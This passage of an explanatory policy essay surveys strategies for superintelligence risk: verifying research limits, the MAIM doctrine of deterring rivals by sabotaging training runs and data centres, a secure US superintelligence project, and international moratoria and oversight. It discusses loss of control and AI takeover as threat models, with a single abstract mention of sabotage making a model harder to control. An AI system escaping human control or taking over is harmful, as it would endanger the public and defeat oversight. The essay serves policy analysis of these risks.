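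Their case would be weaker if developers learned to build superintelligence with much less hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem by examining how inspectors could check limits on research as well as on computing power, though researchers are harder to watch than buildings. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants disagreed about whether red lines on AI that does research by itself would work, and one at a leading company said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

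### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't trust each other to hold back, they might threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence.

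A rival could begin with spying and covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. To keep that situation stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke each response, build data centres away from cities, and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

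In the game above, reliable sabotage would remove the +50 prize. A state that expected its rivals to stop it would have no reason to race, even if it were confident of keeping control. The strategy's main advantage is that it doesn't require leaders to agree on how likely a loss of control is.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat superintelligence as a threat, whether a rival controls it or loses control of it, but they treat less advanced AI as a tool. They also want the United States to compete hard in military AI and chip manufacturing.

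Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals might be unable to monitor such a line and that sabotage might not stop progress.

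AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives examples of two opposite mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, take it for a superintelligence project and attack. Or they might miss a Chinese breakthrough in algorithms because they were watching chips and buildings. Something like the second mistake happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. A government that feared missing a breakthrough might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might strike first.

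Better defences for AI projects could make the situation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if these projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed state and doing nothing.

The historical precedents for sabotage are also less reassuring than they look. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and neither Iran nor North Korea could do as much damage to the United States in return as China could. Sabotage might even cause the accident it was meant to prevent, if tampering with a model's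 training made it harder to control.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an overwhelming lead, so governments should make the impulse to sabotage as stable as possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) partly supports this view. In its simplest game between the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. But the possibility of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the games less stable. Together, these studies make a better case that states would try sabotage than that sabotage would keep the peace.

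Other RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its defences without trying to win the race or slow it. Their approach is close to planning for a hazard, although they are also concerned with hostile states' use of AI.

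MAIM would probably suit intelligence agencies best, because they already know how to spy on foreign projects and disrupt them. It would give them much less reason to watch their own country's laboratories.

### An American superintelligence project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on the dangers of AI. They spent a year working out how a national superintelligence project might operate and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

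Harris and Harris are most worried about theft. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, so a breakthrough at one of them might help China first. They propose a new, highly secure data centre, parts from outside China, stricter staff vetting, and operations to disrupt rival projects. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or small group could use a superintelligence unchecked.

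The project's leaders would have to assess the best available methods of controlling AI and consider the results when deciding what to build and when. This could be a safeguard if they were willing to stop. But Harris and Harris think China has already joined the race, so they also want the project to move fast. A director who believed that another six months of safety tests would give China the lead would face the same pressure as a company does now, with more secrecy and fewer outsiders to object.

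Their plan treats superintelligence mainly as a tool, but also as a threat. They quote a former cyber intelligence operator who expects it to be "a weapon for all intents and purposes", and want American officials to command it. They regard an uncontrolled American system and a Chinese superintelligence as dangers of similar importance, and propose to deal with both by building a secure American one first.

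In the game above, their safeguards would have to cut the risk from 10% to below about 4.8% for racing alone to be better than mutual restraint. At a 4% risk, an American project would have an expected value of +8 for the United States, but −88 for China if China held back. China would therefore have strong reason to join the race or interfere.

Katzke and Futerman think China would probably interfere with a US project to build superintelligence. If China could steal the project's results, the United States would lose its lead; otherwise, China might attack before the project succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to try to stop it. Even a completely successful project would give a few officials or executives enormous power over other Americans. Harris and Harris recognise this danger and propose a chain of command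 to prevent it, but a superintelligence could be far more useful for a coup than a nuclear weapon.

### International limits

A moratorium is the only one of these strategies that treats superintelligence purely as a threat. States would agree not to build it until they had good reason to think they could control it, while continuing to use less advanced AI.

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has warned that a unilateral American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. In the argument, which Roussel and colleagues quote, he also cites the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced more than $53 billion of investment alongside a plan for reaching superintelligence. His objection is strong against stopping alone, but weaker against an agreement that binds both countries. An objection from Hendrycks, Schmidt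 and Wang applies to both. They think that armed forces want some of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Governments have so far discussed much weaker measures. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

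The Paris Call treats advanced AI as a useful product that can be dangerous, which is closer to the tool view than the threat view. Shared alerts could still help governments recognise the first signs of a loss of control, but they would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other, since neither has joined the Call.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set a more ambitious timetable on 23 November, when he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal treats AI as a source of danger that governments must manage together, but it covers AI risks in general and is not a proposal to ban superintelligence. Britain's planned Manchester Compact is similarly broad.

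Independent oversight could supply some of the verification needed in a trust dilemma, if the overseers could inspect American and Chinese projects. Both governments would have to allow the inspections, and both have a veto in the UN Security Council. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, at least six months after the earliest date at which Christiano fears a takeover and about 13 years before Erdil expects full automation. Governments would have to negotiate without knowing whether Christiano's or Erdil's forecast was closer to the truth.
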